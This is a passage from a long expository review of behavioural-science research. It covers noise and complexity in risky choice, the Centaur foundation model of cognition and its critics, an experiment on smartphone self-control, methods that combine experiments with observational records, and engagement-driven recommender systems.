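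Careless answers tend towards the middle of the scale, which makes a 10% chance look overvalued and a 90% chance undervalued, as prospect theory predicts. Among participants with no comprehension errors, the median answer was correct for the certain payments and still followed prospect theory for the lotteries. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, responds that the original result still holds for this group's mean answers, and that the median summarises these data poorly. The re-analysis makes a good case that confusion inflated the original result, but the dispute over means and medians leaves its true size uncertain.

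### Noise that depends on the problem

Inattention would add noise to every problem, but some problems are also harder than others. Enke and Shubatt measured this difficulty with a known-reward task of 2,220 problems, in which participants earned a bonus only if they identified the gamble with the higher average payoff. They used the error rates to build an index of complexity and applied it to a million ordinary choices, including those that Peterson and colleagues had analysed.

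The share of people choosing the gamble with the lower average payoff rose by at least 35 percentage points from the simplest problems to the most complex. Letting the amount of noise vary with complexity improved a standard model's fit by 14%, more than adding all the features of prospect theory did. The complexity index is based on the assumption that whatever makes averages hard to compare also makes people's own preferences hard to work out. This is plausible, and people reported more uncertainty about their choices in problems that scored as complex.

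Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, found a similar pattern when people play against each other. They collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games, each with two players and two options per player. They measured each model's completeness, with a neural network's accuracy as the 100% mark:

| Model | Completeness |
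|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Best behavioural model with the same settings for every game | 86% |
| Model in which both kinds of noise vary by game | 96% |
| Model in which depth of reasoning varies too | 97% |

The two kinds of noise are a player's own unreliability and the unreliability the player expects from the opponent. The first mattered more, and it enters the formula exactly as β does in the Boltzmann model. These results are therefore evidence against using one β for every situation, even within one narrow type of task. A constant share of careless participants can't explain the variation, because the researchers assigned the games at random.

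Zhu and colleagues then built a complexity index for games, based on features such as the number of reasoning steps a game requires. In a follow-up with 500 new games, people took longer and felt less certain in games that scored higher on the index. The correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24), so the index captures only part of what makes a game hard. A designer could use such an index to give less weight to choices people make on complicated screens or menus, after checking that it works in that setting.

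### How many mechanisms, and whose reasons

If behaviour depends so much on the problem, a short list of biases might not be enough to model it. Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, tested this with eight simple rules that have no adjustable numbers. Six compare the gambles, for example by choosing the one with the better worst outcome or the better most likely outcome. Of the other two, one always picks the left option and the other always picks the right.

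For each choice, Seror's method can credit any rule that would have recommended it, and it assigns the credit so that most of it goes to as few rules as possible. The score is the sum of the squares of each rule's share of the credit, so one rule that explained everything would score 1. Together, the left and right rules can always account for every choice. Someone who picks the left option 60% of the time therefore scores at least 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, whatever their reasons.

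The excess over this minimum is what matters, and it was small, averaging 0.028 among 686 participants in the 2018 competition data and 0.006 in the 2015 data. In the 2018 data, three rules were enough to keep 82% of the excess, though that is only about 0.023. The rules were salience (attending to the largest contrast between payoffs), the most likely payoff, and regret.

For 53% of the participants, the concentration was still greater than BEAST would produce. For prospect theory the figure was 62%, but it fell to 23% when Seror also allowed for chance variation in the problems each person received. A few simple rules therefore capture some real structure, but most of the score comes from the left and right rules. Seror warns that a rule's success in this exercise does not show that anyone used it.

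Asking people is a more direct way to find out. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people choose between gambles in 20 problems and write a few sentences about each choice. A language model then checked every explanation for 47 possible reasons, such as avoiding a loss or wanting the larger top prize. It typically found seven reasons per choice, and in 95% of cases the person had chosen the option that most of those reasons favoured.

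That 95% mainly shows that the language model could read the explanations, since people wrote them after choosing and had good reason to defend their choice. A more informative result is that the mix of reasons varied far more between problems than between people, which agrees with the mixture of theories. Regret and expected value came up much less often than simpler reasons. That fits poorly with regret being one of Seror's three rules, though people may find regret hard to put into words.

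Fuławka and colleagues also predicted choices from the reasons that people commonly gave for each problem. These predictions were right 76.3% of the time, compared with 74.8% for prospect theory with its 1992 parameters. The reasons came from other answers to the same 20 problems, so the test does not show how well the method would work on new problems.

People's explanations could still help a system deal with the problem of guessing. Someone who took a dominated gamble might write that they misread the odds or clicked without looking, which the choice alone would not reveal. But Fuławka and colleagues caution that explanations given after a choice are partly reconstructed, so a person who gives a sensible reason may not have had it in mind when choosing.

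## Centaur, a language model trained on 160 psychology experiments

BEAST and the mixture of theories only cover choices between gambles, but people also learn from experience, remember, explore and cooperate. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, July 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. Centaur is a general language model trained on transcripts of psychology experiments.

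### Experiments rewritten as text

The transcripts form a dataset called Psych-101, with 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues looked for public data that recorded every choice and that they could put into words without losing much information, then rewrote each experiment by hand. Psych-101 includes slot-machine games, memory tests, category learning and planning tasks, as well as choices13k and the data from the 2018 competition.

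Each training example is one participant's whole session. It begins with the instructions and then gives, round by round, what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened. In one example, lottery N offers an 80% chance of 4 points, lottery U offers 3 points for certain, and the participant presses U. (This is the first half of the common ratio test.)

Double angle brackets mark each response, and only the text inside them counts towards the loss, the number that training reduces. The loss for a response is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the key the participant pressed. If the participant pressed U and the model gave U a probability of 58%, the loss is 0.54. At 90% it would be 0.11, but it would be 2.30 if the participant had pressed N instead. A model that gives two keys a probability of 50% each has a loss of 0.69 whichever one the participant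 presses. The participant's actual response stays in the transcript, so the model can use it in later predictions.

Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and added small trainable "adapters". Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input X by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

L₁ and L₂ are narrow matrices, and α sets how much they contribute. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has about 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together have 131,072. In total, the adapters added 0.15% to the size of the model. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor, and longer training led to overfitting.

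### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants out of training and compared Centaur with the original Llama and with specialised psychological models. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table shows the average loss, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
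| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A model would get a loss of 0.44 if it gave every actual response a probability of 64%, and a loss of 0.56 if it gave each one 57%. Centaur predicted new participants' responses better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model.

In one planning task, participants choose a spaceship to reach a planet and then ask an alien for treasure. The new cover story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. The new structure was a game with three options, whereas the similar games in Psych-101 had two options or more than three. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on a law school admission test. Centaur also had a lower loss than Llama in six further experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games, although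 the difference was not statistically significant in one of them.

The comparison with specialised models favours Centaur in one respect. Binz and colleagues fitted each specialised model with one set of parameters for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit these models to each person. Centaur, however, could adjust to a person by using their earlier answers.

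A check on choices13k suggests that Centaur's advantage on gambles came from seeing a person's earlier choices in the session. When Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised model. With the earlier choices included, it did better than their estimate of the best possible score, which did not account for them.

Binz and colleagues also tested how well the models could predict response times, using Hick's law, the finding that people take longer to respond when their choice is less predictable. They measured how evenly each model spread its probabilities over the possible responses and used this to predict nearly four million response times. The statistical model based on Centaur explained 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. These percentages include variation attributed to groups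 in the data by the statistical method, so the gaps between them are more informative than the 87% itself.

### Finding what a simpler theory missed

Centaur's predictions don't come with an explanation, but Binz and colleagues used them to improve a theory that people can read. They started with an experiment where participants chose between two products after seeing positive or negative ratings from four experts, who were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% accurate.

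The original study considered three strategies. A person could count the positive ratings, add them up weighted by each expert's accuracy, or follow the most accurate expert who gave the products different ratings, a rule called take-the-best. Binz and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation of the participants' choices, which was that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break a tie.

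This rule fitted better than the original three. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter, while Centaur scored 72.5. Lower scores are better, so the rule was missing some predictable behaviour.

The researchers looked at the ten responses where Centaur's predictions most outperformed the rule's. In these cases, people chose the product that had fewer positive ratings but was liked by a better expert. In one, experts 1 and 4 liked product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 liked product B. The rule predicts B, by three ratings to two, but the participant chose A.

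Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

score = s × (take-the-best score) + (1 − s) × (number of positive ratings)

The take-the-best score gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1.125 and B gets 0.875. For someone with s = 0.9, the combined scores are 1.21 for A and 1.09 for B, so the person leans towards A. With s = 0.5, the scores are 1.56 for A and 1.94 for B, so the person leans towards B. The new formula scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

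This method, scientific regret minimisation, normally requires a large dataset from the experiment being studied. The researchers could use it with fewer than 100 participants because Centaur supplied the benchmark. However, they revised the formula after seeing where it failed and then scored it on the same people, so a new experiment would be a better test.

### Predictions with the task removed

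Critics have asked whether Centaur uses task descriptions at all. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it could outperform specialised models even without the task description. In other tasks, it did worse than those models once the record of earlier choices was removed. People tend to repeat or alternate their responses, and a model can use these habits to predict their choices without any information about the task.

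Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best:

- They removed the instructions. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur again beat the specialised models on all four.
- They removed everything except the keys that participants had pressed. Centaur beat the specialised models on two tasks.

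Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions. But every alteration to the text made Centaur's predictions significantly worse, so it must have been using some of the missing text.

The order to output J is a weaker test than it seems. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant did, and the altered transcripts still showed someone pressing other keys, so J every time would be a bad prediction. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) describes Centaur similarly, as predicting how a story about a participant continues. The paper treats this as a reason for doubt. If all 160 experiments are the same story-completion task for Centaur, success across them doesn't show that it has a general model of the mind.

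*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides the best evidence against the idea that earlier choices explain everything. Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101, then replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic wording, leaving the choices in place. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and their predictions became worse than chance. Missing information alone should not push predictions below chance, so the odd wording may also have disrupted the models' predictions, and the 75.7% may overstate how much they normally rely on those details. Still, a model that relied only on earlier choices would have kept its accuracy.

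Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the researchers behind the *Nature* paper did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's results. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that the broader programme "is not refuted", but that its supporters now have the burden of proof.

### Behaviour unlike a person's

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur outside the range of its training data (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, *Science*). Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and with the right prompt it gave reaction times of 1 millisecond.

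According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Centaur recalled either all of a list or none of it, and Bowers and colleagues had told it to have a perfect memory. That instruction makes the result less surprising, but a person given the same instruction would still forget. Psych-101 includes digit-span tests, and Centaur predicts people's answers in them better than the specialised model. It evidently learned how people respond to lists of ordinary length without learning that human memory has a limit. A designer who used it to test a set of spoken directions could badly misjudge how many steps a listener will remember.

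Namazova and colleagues found problems even in familiar tasks when Centaur had to produce a whole session by itself. Predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is easier. Suppose a person picks the same slot machine for 50 rounds and then switches to the other for 50. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be wrong only once after the first round, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch.

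Namazova and colleagues simulated a game like this, in which the better machine changes halfway through, using a simple learning formula rather than people to generate the choices. Centaur predicted these choices well, but when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the change. In some runs it never switched, although people do switch in such games. Centaur also did poorly on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, in which the sorting rule changes without warning. It was much more likely than people to keep using the old rule or to lose track of the right one.

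Binz and colleagues had also run simulations, with better results. In a slot-machine game called the horizon task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, and the two explored to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues found that in the same game, Centaur did not reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn. A model can therefore earn and explore about as much as people do overall while behaving differently.

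*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) recommends testing such models again in every new domain. In its own data, however, Centaur's answers correlated better with people's than those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did.

### Prediction without a theory

Accurate prediction would not satisfy many psychologists anyway. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues praise Psych-101 as a resource but argue that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that Centaur offers no mechanism and could probably model any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced it.

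Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tested this argument on the planning task with spaceships. They gave other language models information about the task without training them on it, and these models matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. A good match is therefore weak evidence that a model works the way the mind does.

Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a finished theory as the next step, and the study of product ratings shows how they would do it. Oh and Gobet suggest a similar use for these models, which is to estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. Psychologists can then see how much of that predictable behaviour a theory doesn't yet account for.

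### Larger datasets and a successor

Binz, Akata and colleagues released Psych-201 in May 2026 with the paper *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The dataset contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants, though they had aimed for 100 million choices, according to the project's page, *Psych-201*. They used it to test Centaur on tasks outside its training data, and Centaur's extra training improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is the closest they have come to answering the criticism that Centaur overfits.

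Oh and Gobet's results are less encouraging. On 18 experiments from Psych-201, only three of their 14 models beat the best language model that had not been trained on human choices. Larger models were clearly better on these unfamiliar experiments, although a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Oh and Gobet's reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar ones.

Companies make the assistants people use by training a base model further to follow instructions or reason correctly. The main finding from Psych-201 is that this training made models worse at predicting human responses in almost every comparison. The effect was small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction training, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite what a base model has learned about human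 biases. They also found that telling a model a participant's age, nationality and other details made almost no difference to its predictions.

A person's behaviour in other tasks may be more useful than such details, but Psych-101 does not link the same people across experiments. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, who each did several of 12 tasks. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's behaviour in another.

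When the new model predicted choices involving risk or delay from a person's behaviour in a different category of task, its average loss was 0.720, compared with 0.802 for Centaur, which had been retrained for the comparison, and 0.735 for a general language model. The gain over the general model is small, but it depended on having earlier behaviour from the person being predicted. An assistant also has to predict from one kind of behaviour to another when it has seen someone shop and has to help them plan a trip.

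### Errors without labels

Centaur offers designers predictions for many tasks that have no good theory. They could also keep a simpler model that separates a person's wants from their errors, and use Centaur to check it, as in the study of product ratings. Centaur itself doesn't separate the two, and neither does the network pretrained on BEAST. In one memory test, participants press one key if a letter matches the letter two places back, and another key if it doesn't. When someone presses the wrong key, Centaur is rewarded for predicting that key. It also learned from choices13k, so it has probably absorbed some of the careless answers that Thomas and colleagues found there.

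In the memory test, the transcript contains everything needed to work out the right answer. Researchers could label the errors in such experiments automatically and train a model to predict both what a person will do and what would have been correct. Psych-101 would then be a large source of known-reward data. Automatic labelling would not work for choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, where the right answer depends on what the person wants.

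Errors can be hard to label even when the goal is clear. Suppose the participant who chose product A simply wanted the better product, and the experts' errors were independent. A was then almost as good a choice as B, even though B had more positive ratings and also wins if each rating is weighted by the expert's accuracy. Expert 1's rating favours A by odds of 9 to 1, the ratings of experts 2 and 3 together favour B by 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, and expert 4 liked both. The chance that B is better is therefore only about 51%. Centaur predicted the participant's choice well, but a designer would need this separate calculation to know that the choice hardly needed correcting.

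## Joining an experiment on phone use to records of use

A phone can log how long its owner spends on each app, but not how long the owner would have liked to spend. Whether an hour on Instagram was too long depends on what the person wants, so researchers can't mark it as an error the way they could a wrong answer in a memory test. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) combined logged use with a randomised experiment to estimate how much of that use people would rather have avoided.

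### Payments and time limits

The three economists recruited American adults with Android phones through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in spring 2020. The 1,933 people in the final sample each installed Phone Dashboard, which recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, where participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day before the experiment.

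The researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks, up to $150. Separately, they gave a random 60% of participants the option to set daily limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override a limit immediately.

The bonus lowered use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three weeks. This suggests that use is partly a habit. Access to limits lowered use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, though about half of that time moved to other apps on the phone.

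About 89% of the people with access to the limit function set a limit low enough to restrict their usual use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the function for three weeks. Before the experiment, only 5% of the sample used any app to limit their phone use, so a designer who looked only at ordinary records might have concluded that hardly anyone wanted limits. The 89% figure probably overstates how many people wanted limits, because the surveys guided people through setting them.

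### From 24 minutes to 48

Allcott and colleagues model self-control problems as temptation. In the moment, people choose as though each hour on the apps were worth some extra amount that they would not have counted in advance. This plays the same role as present bias. The estimate takes four steps:

1. The bonus shows how use responds to price. A payment of $2.50 an hour lowered use by 0.93 hours a day, so it would take $2.68 to lower it by a full hour.
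2. The limits show the size of the temptation, on the assumption that they remove all of it. They lowered use by 24.3 minutes (0.405 hours) a day in the first three weeks, so the temptation is worth 0.405 × 2.68 = $1.09 an hour.
3. The effects that lasted after the bonus show the strength of habit. An extra minute a day in one three-week period directly adds 0.34 minutes in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and so on, for a total of 0.49. Those minutes feed the habit too, so removing temptation permanently would lower use by 24.3/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes.
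4. The logs from before the experiment show each person's usual use, and the model sets how much the person likes the apps so as to match it. The average was 153 minutes, and 48 is 31% of that.

The experiment therefore supplies the bias, and the logs supply the level of use to which the model applies it.

The 24 minutes are close to a direct measurement, but the doubling to 48 is less certain. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over the 12 weeks, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that motivation may have faded, or that habits respond differently to limits and to prices. The model also assumes that use falls in a straight line as the price rises, and that one person's use doesn't affect anyone else's. They call the 31% estimate conservative because most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger ones. The slight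 decline in the limits' effect is still a reason to treat the 31% as a forecast and the 16% as the measured result.

The $4.20 that people would give up for the limits is a useful check on the model. Without habit, the model puts the loss from temptation at half of 0.405 × $1.09, or $0.22 a day. (The loss is only half the product because the first unwanted minutes are almost worth having and only the last ones cost the full amount.) Over three weeks this comes to $4.62, which is close to $4.20. Because the sum is small, an assistant that enforced limits clumsily could easily cost people more than it saved them.

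The effect of self-control problems varies widely around the average. A policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), also called *Digital addiction*, estimates it at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An assistant that aimed to cut everyone's use by 31% would have the wrong target for both groups.

### Three people with the same log

A simplified example shows why the log was not enough to work out desired use. Suppose someone's phone records 120 minutes of use a day, and a charge of 1 unit per minute would reduce this by 40 minutes. Asked in advance, the person would choose a charge of 0.75 units per minute, provided the money was returned later as a fixed sum. That charge would reduce use by 0.75 × 40 = 30 minutes, so 30 of the 120 minutes are unwanted and desired use is 90 minutes.

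As a formula,

minutes = 40 × (a + g − p)

where a is the value of the first minute as the person judges it in advance, g is the temptation and p is the charge. With no charge, 120 minutes of use means that a + g = 3. Many pairs of numbers add up to 3:

| a | g | Logged use | Use with a charge of 1 | Desired use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 120 | 80 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 120 | 80 | 60 |

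A longer log would only confirm the figure of 120. Even an experiment with charges could not tell these three people apart, because they all respond to the charge in the same way. They differ in the charge they would choose beforehand. The first would refuse any charge, the second would choose 0.75 and the third would choose 1.5.

Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, show that a rush just before a deadline in a log of when people act is not evidence of present bias, even though present-biased people put off unpleasant tasks. In their example, two people each have 30 days to pay a parking fine, and the trouble of paying varies from day to day. One has no present bias, and the other has a present-bias factor b of 0.8 and knows it. With slightly different distributions of trouble, their chances of paying differ by less than half a percentage point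 on every day, and both have about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they haven't paid by then.

Heidhues and Strack proved that this holds generally for people who are either fully aware or fully unaware of their bias. Whenever the chance of acting rises towards the deadline, any degree of present bias fits the record under some distribution of costs. Researchers usually assume a convenient distribution, and that choice can determine their estimate of the bias. In another example, the simulated person has no present bias, and the analyst knows the mean and spread of the payoffs but has to guess the shape of their distribution. Assuming a normal distribution gives an estimated b of 0.82, and assuming an extreme-value distribution gives 0.56.

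This also weakens the inference about Alice, the procrastinator, whose work was equally hard every day. If the difficulty had varied, she might have been waiting for an easier day.

### What panel data add

An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen shows why it helps to follow the same people over time, as in panel data. When people chose a snack a week ahead, about 50% picked a healthy one. When they got a surprise chance to change their minds, only about 20% picked a healthy one. If different people had answered each time, as in cross-sectional data, the researchers would have known only that the share fell by about 30 percentage points. They couldn't have told whether 30% of people switched to the unhealthy snack, or 40% did and 10% switched the other way. With panel data, researchers can distinguish these cases and see which plans people abandon.

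Panel data alone don't show why a person's app use continues. Someone who uses an app heavily in both March and April may like it, or using it in March may have created a habit. The bonus separated these explanations because it changed use for a randomly chosen group, and the difference persisted after the payments ended.

A change of plan doesn't prove that someone is inconsistent. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2021) describe a person who will prefer an unhealthy snack by 1 unit on 80% of days, but will feel overfull on the other 20% and prefer the healthy one by 5. In advance, the healthy snack is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units. This person plans to eat the healthy snack and changes the plan 80% of the time, without any present bias. Roughly speaking, they proved that this kind of explanation is ruled out only when a person chooses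 something in advance that they are then certain to reject.

They also describe how to avoid the problem by asking people at both dates how much they would pay to have one option instead of the other. If money is equally valuable on every kind of day, a consistent person's later answers should average to the earlier one. In the snack example, the person would pay 0.2 units in advance for the healthy option, and the later answers of 5 and −1, weighted by how likely each is, also average 0.2. If the later average were clearly lower, changing circumstances could not explain the difference.

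Demand for limits is useful evidence for a similar reason. People who only expect their circumstances to change have a reason to keep their options open, so they should not want limits. Some participants in such studies may accept a limit by mistake or to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues think this is less likely in their study because people kept their limits for weeks.

### Putting both sources into one model

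A designer with an experiment and a much larger set of records can use the experimental result as a prior, which the records may then revise. Suppose an experiment like the simplified one gives an estimate of 0.75 for the temptation g, with a standard error of 0.15, and a new user logs 120 minutes a day. If nothing else is known about a, the log shows that a + g = 3 but does not change the estimate of g. The user's estimated desired use is 90 minutes a day, with a standard error of 40 × 0.15 = 6 minutes, and a longer log would not reduce that error.

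With choices13k, the advantage of starting from BEAST disappeared as the human data grew. Those data could correct BEAST's predictions because they were what BEAST was predicting. Records of phone use can't correct an estimate of temptation in the same way, so an error in the prior will remain.

The other standard method fits both sources at once. The designer writes down how probable each set of data would be and looks for the values that make the total as large as possible:

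log-likelihood = log P(experimental choices | bias) + log P(records | bias, wants)

Both terms include the same bias, but only the second includes what people want in daily life. The method uses all the information, and it works well if both parts of the model are right. If the model of the records is wrong, the records can outweigh the experiment because there are so many of them. Suppose the experiment gives b = 0.75 with a standard error of 0.05, and the records, with a badly chosen distribution of costs, give 0.95 with a standard error of 0.005. A joint fit weights each estimate by one over its squared standard error, so the records count a hundred times as much as the experiment and the joint estimate is about 0.948.

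Designers should therefore compare the two estimates before merging them. A gap of four standard errors, as here, means the bias differs between the settings or one of the models is wrong. Designers can also estimate the bias from the experiment first and hold it fixed while fitting the records. Allcott and colleagues did essentially this, and so did Reddy and colleagues when they learned players' beliefs before inferring rewards.

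### Correcting records with an experiment

Experiments often end before the outcome that matters can be measured. Records cover that outcome, but the people in them chose their own circumstances, which distorts comparisons between them. *The Experimental Selection Correction Estimator* (Athey, Chetty and Imbens, 2025) uses an experiment's short-term result to measure this distortion, then removes it from the long-term result in the records. In the paper's example, smaller classes raised test scores in Tennessee's STAR experiment, which assigned children to classes at random, but were associated with lower scores in ordinary school records.

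This example of the correction uses invented numbers. Suppose small classes raise test scores by 5 points in the experiment, but children in small classes score 3 points lower in the records. If the true effect is the same in both places, the children in small classes must have been 8 points weaker for other reasons. Suppose also that, among children in classes of the same size, each extra point on the test goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher. The 8 points then account for a graduation rate 4 percentage points lower. If the graduation rate in the records is only 3 percentage points lower in small classes, the classes themselves must have raised it by 1 percentage point.

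Athey and colleagues estimate from the real data that reducing class sizes by 25% raises the high school graduation rate by 0.7 percentage points. The usual remedy, adjusting for the characteristics in the records, had not changed the misleading estimates.

The key assumption, latent unconfoundedness, is that the same hidden factors affect both third-grade scores and graduation. Among children who would score the same in a class of a given size, the size of the class they actually attended must be unrelated to whether they would graduate after a class of that given size. This would fail if schools put often-absent children in small classes, and absence led those children to drop out without lowering their third-grade scores.

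The method also works only if the experiment's result holds for the people in the records, after allowing for known differences between the groups. *Using Experiments to Correct for Selection in Observational Studies* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, explains that a gap between the two sources could come from distorted records or from a real difference in the effect between the populations, and the researcher has to decide which. If small classes really helped the children in the records less than those in Tennessee, the correction would wrongly treat that difference as a distortion in the records.

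A phone company could use the same method to find out whether time limits help people sleep better a year later. People who choose to set limits probably already had more trouble with their phones, so a simple comparison would make limits look harmful. A 12-week experiment could show how large that distortion is in the short-term data. The method would estimate the effect of limits on sleep, but the company would still have to find out whether users think better sleep is worth the lost time online.

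Other researchers are extending this approach. *Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (2022) deals with hidden factors that continue to distort long-term results. In *Long-Term Quantile Treatment Effects with Combined Experimental and Observational Data*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate effects across the whole distribution of outcomes. This would suit phone use, because the average is a poor guide to the heaviest users.

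### Whether a bias carries over

All these methods require a bias, or the effect of a treatment, to be similar in the experiment and in the records. There is good reason to doubt this for present bias, because estimates of it change even with small changes to the experiment. *How Soon Is Now?* (Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela, 2016) reports that b for money was between 0.902 and 0.924 when people received same-day payments immediately after the session, but finds no present bias when the money came later the same day. Reddinger (2025) found far greater present bias when the consequence of a decision was certain as well as immediate.

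Opening an app brings an immediate and nearly certain reward. A value of b from an experiment with delayed payments would therefore probably understate the bias in phone use, and a system that relied on it would mistake some temptation for preference. The gap between the meta-analysis averages, 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards, could change how the system explains a choice. Suppose someone takes a small treat now instead of one worth 20% more next week, and that ordinary discounting is negligible. With b = 0.938, the later treat is worth 1.2 × 0.938 = 1.13 times the immediate one, so present bias can't explain the choice and the system would attribute it to some other reason for preferring the first treat. With b = 0.750, the later treat is worth only 0.90 times the immediate one, so present bias alone can explain the choice.

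Measures of risk-taking have a similar problem. BEAST did well in its own competition but poorly on 15 other experiments with gambles. If a model can do well on one set of gambles and fail on another, its success in the laboratory is weak evidence that it will predict choices about insurance or investments.

Carrying one person's bias over from the experiment to the records is harder still. Strack and Taubinsky conclude from recent data that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in how they revise their plans. A person's b from a single session may therefore be a poor guide to their next decision.

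Measures taken in the setting itself look more promising. In the phone study, both treatments improved a combined index of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had said at the start that they wanted to restrict their phone use as among others. Designers may learn more from a few questions about the behaviour concerned, or from a small trial of optional limits among their own users, than from a precise estimate based on choices about money.

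A measurement goes out of date even if it comes from the right setting. Allcott and colleagues point out that short videos have become far more popular since their 2020 experiment, and may be among the most engaging features of social media. Their participants were also adults, with an average age of 34, so a company that used the 48 minutes to set limits for teenagers would be guessing that it applies to them.

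## Recommender systems that learn from clicks

The apps in the phone study use recommenders, which are programs that decide what to show each person by predicting what that person will do next. Designers usually treat the predicted behaviour as a measure of what the person wants, so the estimate reflects temptation and habit as well as real interest.

### From clicks to a ranking

According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, Facebook's video recommender first uses a lightweight model to select about 1,000 videos for a user. Other models predict how relevant each video will be. The system then scores the top 200 and shows the highest-scoring ones first.

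The predictions are mostly about engagement, meaning clicks, comments, viewing time and similar behaviour. In April 2023 Twitter's recommender predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A simple score of this type might be

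score = P(like) + 5 × P(comment) + 2 × expected minutes watched

Suppose a cookery lesson has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 0.5 minutes. It scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.15. A video of two people shouting at each other has a 4% chance of a like, a 6% chance of a comment and an expected viewing time of 0.8 minutes. It scores 0.04 + 0.30 + 1.60 = 1.94, so it is ranked first. All the predictions could be accurate even if the person would rather have seen the cookery lesson.

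The system learns the probabilities from the person's history and from people with similar histories. The weights 1, 5 and 2 act as a reward function, but nobody inferred them from what this person wants. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that the most common signals disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

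In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model to examine whether a company that cared only about its users' welfare would still harm them by maximising engagement. They compare the company to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

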